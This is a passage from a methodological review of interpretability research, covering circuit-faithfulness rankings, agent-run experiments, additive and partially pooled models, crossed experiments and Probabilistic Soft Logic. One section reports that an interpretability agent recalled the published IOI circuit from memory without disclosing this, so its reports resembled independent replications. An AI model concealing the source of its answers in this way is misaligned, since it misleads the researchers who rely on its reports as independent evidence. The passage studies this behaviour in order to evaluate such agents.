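| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
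| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Edge-SP learns through training which edges to keep. With replacement values from other prompts, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance, and the losses were small. Each circuit was tested on 100 new prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of one percentage point is about three of 300 runs. Some of these misrankings could easily be sampling noise.

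Zero ablation gave worse results, with nearly half of the pairs misranked and an average loss of almost 12 points for Edge-SP. Part of this may be because Geng and colleagues always judged performance on new prompts with replacement values from other prompts, even when they used zero ablation to measure faithfulness. As Miller and colleagues argued, the two ablations can correspond to different definitions of the circuit. The results also measure only how well each circuit reproduces the model's answers, which doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

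Geng and colleagues trace the problem to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. They could try up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success easier, but for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

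Using several faithfulness metrics gives only limited protection against choosing the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics, though the loss was at least five points in only 144 of these. All three scores came from the same runs with the same replaced signals, so they shared whatever distortion the ablation caused. Counting them as three independent votes would be the same mistake as counting EAP and EAP-IG as two.

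### Automated agents that remember the answer

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, but their results may not be independent evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a known circuit, designed its own experiments and described what each component does. GPT-5 then compared its descriptions with the published ones for six circuits. The agent often matched the human researchers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments.

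When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their published roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. The agent never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it usually avoided the original paper's terms, so its reports could easily be mistaken for independent replications. If an agent would give the published answer whether or not it is true, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should be given no weight.

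The researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence and not just its memory. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it had memorized the answer. Its agreement with the IOI paper is therefore some evidence for the paper's findings, but weaker evidence than a replication by someone who had never read it.

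An agent's disagreement with a published claim may be more informative than its agreement, since an agent that remembered the claim would be more likely to agree with it. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, where the original study applied it.

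They also propose a test that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For IOI, they scored groupings of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in other groups. The published grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. An agent could still propose a grouping from memory, but its score would depend on how the model behaves when heads' weights are swapped.

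## Joint modelling of conflicting findings

Joint modelling includes the reasons why reports differ in the analysis, whereas greedy conflict resolution and averaging ignore them. It can mean fitting one statistical model to all the measurements, with terms for differences between models, checkpoints and methods, to estimate how much each difference contributes to a disagreement. It can also mean finding a single mechanism that explains all the conflicting observations and why those differences lead to disagreement. In the group multiplication dispute, rho-sets explained most of the conflicting observations.

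### Separating model from method

The simplest statistical model adds up separate contributions:

measured effect = baseline + model term + checkpoint term + method term + error.

In the invented example, ablating a head removed 0.50 of the behaviour in model 1 with method A (report A1), 0.30 in model 1 with method B (B1), and 0.10 in model 2 with method B (B2). The standard errors were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. Each model has only one checkpoint, so the checkpoint term drops out.

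Suppose researchers had only A1 and B2, which are 0.40 apart. Changing the model could account for the whole gap, or changing the method could. Changing the model could also lower the result by 0.60 while changing the method raises it by 0.20. All of these explanations fit the two reports exactly, so researchers could not calculate from those reports alone which one is correct.

B1 makes the choice possible because it shares a model with A1 and a method with B2. If A1 is the baseline, then

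- the method term for B is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, with a standard error of 0.11;
- the model term for model 2 is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, with a standard error of 0.14.

The sum of the method and model terms, −0.40, is clearly different from zero, but neither term is clearly different from zero on its own. An error in B1 moves the two terms in opposite directions. If the true value of B1 were 0.20, the method term would be −0.30 and the model term −0.10.

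The additive model also predicts the result of applying method A to model 2, which nobody has done. The prediction is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.15. Running the experiment would test for an interaction, which is a method effect that differs between models. If the result were 0.50, for example, method A would show no difference between the models while method B showed one of 0.20, and no single model term could describe both.

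However, one more report would be a weak test. If its standard error were 0.05, only a result above about 0.61 or below zero would be convincing evidence of an interaction. If all four reports were that precise, a departure of 0.20 from the prediction would be twice its own standard error.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. The additive model assumes that method B always finds 0.20 less than method A. An analyst could equally assume that B always finds 60% of what A finds, which predicts 0.10/0.6 = 0.17 for the missing experiment. A result of 0.17 would fit this second model exactly but count as a small interaction under the additive one.

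### Partial pooling

An analyst comparing more than a few models or methods has to decide how much the results for one should influence the estimates for another. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes three options. Complete pooling gives every group the same value, no pooling estimates each group separately, and partial pooling gives each group its own value but assumes the values come from a common distribution.

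Under partial pooling, the estimate for a group lies between its own result and the overall mean:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = σ² / (σ² + SE²).

σ is the standard deviation of the true values across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose researchers have tested many models with method B, and the true effects average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Model 2's result is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, so w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.20. If the standard error were 0.05, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 0.14. Imprecise results therefore move further towards the mean than precise ones.

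Partial pooling can improve accuracy when each group has little data. *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026) fitted systems of differential equations to 20 small datasets. Partial pooling gave an average error of 8.26, compared with 11.77 for separate fits of the same kind. Its uncertainty intervals were also narrower, with an average relative width of 0.35 compared with 0.58.

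Researchers already use partial pooling to evaluate AI. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, which partially pools the results of language model evaluations. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) uses partial pooling to stabilize its estimates of how much each method's results vary when the training samples are small. It also adds a term for each training sample, because methods trained on the same sample tend to do well or badly together.

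A shared term of this kind could account for the overlap between nearly identical methods such as EAP and EAP-IG, which would count as independent in a vote. Another could account for differences between prompts, since Méloux and colleagues found that a component's effect varies widely between them.

### Crossed experiments

Partial pooling can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method if the two always change together. Suppose ten more teams test model 1 with method A, and ten more test model 2 with method B. Their results would make the estimate of the 0.40 gap very precise, but would give no information about how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the method. A single test of model 1 with method B, even a rough one, would give more information about that split than all twenty.

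Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Five separate studies, each with its own model and method, give five results but have nine unknowns: a baseline, four model terms and four method terms. A crossed experiment applies every method to every model. With five models and four methods, it gives 20 results for eight unknowns, which leaves plenty of information for detecting interactions. An analyst can still estimate an additive model from an incomplete grid, as long as a chain of shared models and methods links all the results, as B1 links A1 to B2.

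Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, ran a crossed experiment on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity along which correct programs score higher than incorrect ones, then used it to pick the one correct program out of four. They varied how they calculated the direction, where they read the activity, how they worded the prompts, which programs they used to find the direction, and which benchmark they tested it on. Across the four models, these choices made 576 combinations.

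They then calculated how much of the variation in accuracy each choice explained, using the runs in which the direction came from the same benchmark as the test. The choice of model explained 14% and the method of calculation 7%. The benchmark explained less than 1% by itself but 47% once they included its interactions with other choices, so an additive statistical model would have missed almost all of its influence.

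Part of the results table for one model, OpenCoder, shows an interaction of this kind. In these runs, the researchers used principal component analysis and prompts that did not mention correctness. They read the activity either at the last token or averaged over the response.

| Source of the direction | Tested on | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | BigCodeBench | 39.5% | 61.8% |
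| Same benchmark | HumanEval | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | 19.1% | 49.5% |
| MBPP+ | HumanEval | 71.0% | 53.7% |

Averaging is better on BigCodeBench and worse on HumanEval. If we predict the fourth figure in the first two rows from the other three, as in the invented example, we get 65.5 + 61.8 − 39.5 = 87.8%. The real figure is 51.6%, much closer to the plain average of the other three, 55.6%.

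As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the benchmark and the source of the direction change together in such runs, so either could cause the reversal. In the last two rows, the direction comes from a third dataset, MBPP+, which avoids this problem, and the reversal remains. The additive prediction for the last figure is now 101.4%, which is impossible. Working with log-odds would keep the prediction below 100%, but it would still be 91%.

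These figures come from one of the strongest interactions in the study, so they are a hard case for an additive model. The calculation method had a more consistent effect. Subtracting the average activity for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones tended to work better than principal component analysis on both benchmarks. The interactions may also look larger than they are, because the analysis divides all the variation among 63 terms and leaves none for noise. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which fits similar models to scores on alignment benchmarks, includes only interactions between pairs of choices and treats more complicated ones as unexplained variation.

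The answer also depends on which outcome the analyst models. Mahale measured how much each analytic choice contributed to variation in circuit size for indirect object identification (IOI). The combination of ablation and source of corrupted inputs explained 78.8% of the variation, ablation by itself 4.4% and the metric 0.7%. Part of the 78.8% may come from the design, because two of the ablations never use corrupted inputs and Mahale therefore could not fully cross the two choices. But fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the final statements about the model more than fixing any other choice. An analyst who used the circuit-size results to decide what to standardise would have chosen the ablation, and the statements would have disagreed almost as often as before.

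Interactions can change during training as well. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the probability of a correct answer can be split into one term for the fact and one for the task. The data contradicted this at every checkpoint. The share of the variation due to the interaction between fact and task rose from about 4% to 10% during the first stage of training and was 21% to 23% in the post-trained models. These figures use normalised probabilities. With raw probabilities, the interaction's share in the final model was 41%, which again shows how much the scale matters.

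Some comparisons hold when the method changes. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, and ranked them by the relative size of their circuits. For two kinds of circuit, the ranking was the same whether they treated the two parts of an attention head that determine where it attends as one component or as two. An additive method term would have this effect, because it shifts every result by the same amount. The ranking can therefore be more reliable than the sizes.

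Partial pooling is a compromise between ignoring interactions and giving every combination its own unrestricted term. The analyst includes all the interactions but assumes that most are small. Suppose combinations in the invented example typically depart from the additive pattern by 0.10. The prediction for method A on model 2 is still 0.30, but its standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The analyst can't estimate the 0.10 from the three reports and has to get it from crossed experiments on similar models and methods.

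### One mechanism behind several results

A method term gives the size of a difference without explaining it. Suppose that method A sets the head's output to zero and method B sets it to its average. The output may have a part that is constant across prompts and a part that varies. Zeroing removes both parts, while averaging removes only the varying part. All three reports follow if the constant part contributes 0.20 of the behaviour in both models and the varying part contributes 0.30 in model 1 and 0.10 in model 2.

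This explanation also predicts 0.30 for the missing experiment, but unlike the additive model, it predicts that the two methods should agree in any model where the head's average output is zero. Researchers can measure that average without ablating anything, so they could tell in advance in which models the method term should be zero.

One candidate explanation of this sort for the dispute over factual recall in Qwen models is that early attention passes the subject's name to the MLP layers that look up the fact. The order in which these components work would then explain why restoring and severing attention give conflicting results, even though the conflict looks like an interaction between component and method.

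Statistical modelling would not have produced the rho-set account, because the two earlier teams disagreed about which algorithm the networks used, and the structure missing from their accounts was in the weights. But a unifying mechanism may not explain all the networks covered by the findings it unifies. The rho-set account, for example, fitted only about half of the networks trained on S5. Establishing how often a mechanism applies, and in which models, is a statistical problem.

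### Probabilistic Soft Logic

Many findings are statements rather than measurements. For these, Lan and colleagues, in their 2026 paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), propose a system based on Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL). Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, set out how it works. Every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, and weighted rules connect the statements. The logical operations become arithmetic:

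- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(x + y − 1, 0)
- "if x then y" holds completely when y is at least x, and otherwise falls short by x − y.

PSL multiplies each rule's shortfall, or its square, by the rule's weight to get a penalty. It then finds the truth values that minimize the total penalty.

Suppose one report supports the claim that a head is important, with a strength of 0.9, and another rejects it, with a strength of 0.8. The rule "if the first report supports the claim, it is true" has a weight of 3, and the rule "if the second report rejects the claim, it is false" has a weight of 1. If y is the truth value of the claim, the penalties are

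3 × max(0.9 − y, 0) and 1 × max(y − 0.2, 0).

With linear penalties, every increase of 0.1 in y saves 0.3 on the first rule and costs 0.1 on the second, so y rises all the way to 0.9. Bach and colleagues call this behaviour "winner take all". With squared penalties, the best value is a compromise:

y = (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.725.

For two conflicting reports, PSL gives the same results as the simpler procedures. With linear penalties it selects the stronger claim, as greedy conflict resolution does, and with squared penalties it takes a weighted average. The value of 0.725 is a degree of support and need not be the probability that the claim is true. Weights of 300 and 100 would give the same value, so it does not show how much evidence there is.

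PSL adds something new when its rules include the circumstances of each report. Suppose the rejection is based on another model, and the evidence that the two heads correspond has a strength of only 0.5. The second rule becomes "if the report rejects the claim and the heads correspond, the claim is false". The condition has a truth value of 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, so the rule now only requires y to be 0.7 or less. With squared penalties, y rises from 0.725 to 0.85, because a finding about a head that may not correspond is weaker evidence against the claim.

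PSL can also handle large collections of claims. Allowing values between 0 and 1 turns the search for the best consistent set into a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. If the penalties are linear and the rules are ordinary logical ones, the results can be rounded back to true or false so that the satisfied rules carry, on average, at least three quarters of the maximum possible weight.

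### Auditing claims through their sources

Lan and colleagues want to use such rules to track what each claim depends on. In their claim-dependency graphs, each claim links to its specific evidence and assumptions, such as a single plot instead of a whole paper. Readers can follow the links, add reasons, and mark a link as weak or strong. If someone shows that an assumption is false, the system lowers the score of every claim that depends on it and alerts the people who follow those claims.

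Researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, so each can build their own version of the graph, called a view, and copy or revise other people's views. Public views would be open to everyone, to verified users or to verified experts. Lan and colleagues describe the scores as suggestions for people to check. They also accept that no graph can list every reason for a claim.

Lan and colleagues use the claim that a circuit is minimal as their worked case. The observed quantities include which edges are in the circuit, whether it performs well enough, and how much removing each edge lowers performance. From these, PSL would infer whether each edge is critical or removable and how close the circuit is to minimal, then give it a grade. Lan and colleagues list these quantities but give no weighted rules connecting them and report no results for the case. They also list several alternatives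 to PSL.

| System | How it would judge whether a circuit is minimal |
|---|---|
| Markov logic networks | Weighted rules about statements that are either true or false, giving a probability that the circuit is minimal |
| DeepProbLog | Logical rules combined with neural networks that estimate probabilities from the model's activity |
| Neural theorem provers | Logical patterns matched approximately against learned representations of the activity |
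| Causal Bayesian networks | A diagram of causes and effects, used to estimate what removing an edge would do |

They mention Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of combining uncertain evidence, as a further option.

Lan and colleagues ran only a much simpler tool, in which a language model checked a written explanation of a toy IOI circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation met eight but included no tests of several seeds or different ways of breaking ties. The tool checks whether the text describes evidence, not whether that evidence is sound. Nobody appears to have tried the PSL proposal on a real dispute, including the one over group multiplication that opens their paper.

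Automated auditing of single studies has gone further. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which runs a study's code as well as reading its report. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts. In one replication, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the original. MechEvalAgent also flagged a replication of the IOI work that reported strong support for its hypothesis even though the circuit's performance was −4.2%. Checks like these could improve the evidence used in a joint model, but they do not combine studies that disagree.

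### When a joint model misleads

A joint model assumes that the datasets it combines have something in common, and it can do worse than separate analyses if that assumption is false. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) tested this on simulated sequences that change abruptly at two points. When every sequence changed at the same points, pooling 16 or more gave a perfect score of 1.00 for locating the changes, compared with about 0.89 for separate analyses. When a quarter or half of the sequences changed elsewhere, pooling four or more lowered the score substantially, while the separate analyses were unaffected. Pooling results for "the same" head across seeds would carry a similar risk if some of the heads did not correspond.

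Logical rules can be wrong in the same way. In an example from Bach and colleagues, the evidence is 0.9 for one statement and 0.6 for another, and a strict rule says the two values can't add up to more than 1. Squared penalties then give values of 0.65 and 0.35. This is reasonable if only one of the statements can be true. In 2023, an auditor might well have applied such a rule to the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication. The rule would have lowered the support for both, although most of the observations behind them later proved compatible.

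Setting the weights is also difficult. PSL can learn them, but only from examples with known truth values. Lan and colleagues expect automatic learning to replace setting weights by hand, yet no collection of settled interpretability disputes exists to learn from. Models with built-in circuits are the nearest substitute, though the ranking of methods on one such model poorly predicted their ranking on GPT-2 Small.

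Published studies also rarely overlap enough in design, as Miller and colleagues found when they compared ablation choices. Much of the literature therefore resembles A1 and B2 without B1, and a joint model of it would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the missing combinations.

But a flexible statistical model can make any conflict disappear. If it has a separate term for every combination of model and method, it fits every possible result, so no result could prove it wrong. PSL has the same weakness. In the earlier example, if the correspondence between the two heads is left unknown, setting it to 0.3 or lower removes both penalties, and the claim keeps its full 0.9. Anyone who dislikes a finding from another model could dismiss it this way. The best protection is to commit to a prediction, such as 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15 for method A on model 2, before running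 the next experiment.

### Comparing the three procedures

No published study appears to have compared greedy conflict resolution, weighting by reliability and joint modelling on conflicting mechanistic claims. Lan and colleagues call for experiments that compare the logical systems but report none.

The closest work to joint modelling is the 2025 shared task summarised by Arad and colleagues, in which one team merged edge scores and another replaced greedy selection with exact selection. These experiments compared ways of finding a good circuit for one model and task at a time, and none estimated separate terms for models and methods.

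Existing crossed experiments could provide a fairer test. Researchers could hide some of the results in a grid like the one from Ribeiro and colleagues, predict them with each procedure, and compare the errors. Joint modelling would not necessarily do better. In the first two rows of the OpenCoder table, the additive model missed the hidden result by 36 percentage points, while the plain average missed it by 4.
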